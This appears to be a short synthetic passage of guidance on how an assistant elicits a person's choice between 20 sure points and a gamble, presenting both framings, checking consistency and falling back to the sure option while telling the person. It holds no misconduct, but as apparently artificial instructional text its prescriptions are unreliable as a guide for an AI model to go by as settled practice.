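It is safer to present the choice both ways at once: "You can have 20 points, or you can take a gamble that gives 105 points to 20 people in every 100 and nothing to the other 80. Most people who gamble end up 20 points worse off than if they had taken the sure points." If the person gives the same answer when asked again with the options reversed, the assistant can act on it and remember it for similar choices. If the answer keeps changing, the person may have no settled preference. The assistant can then choose the option that would do less harm if wrong, which here is the 20 points, and tell the person.
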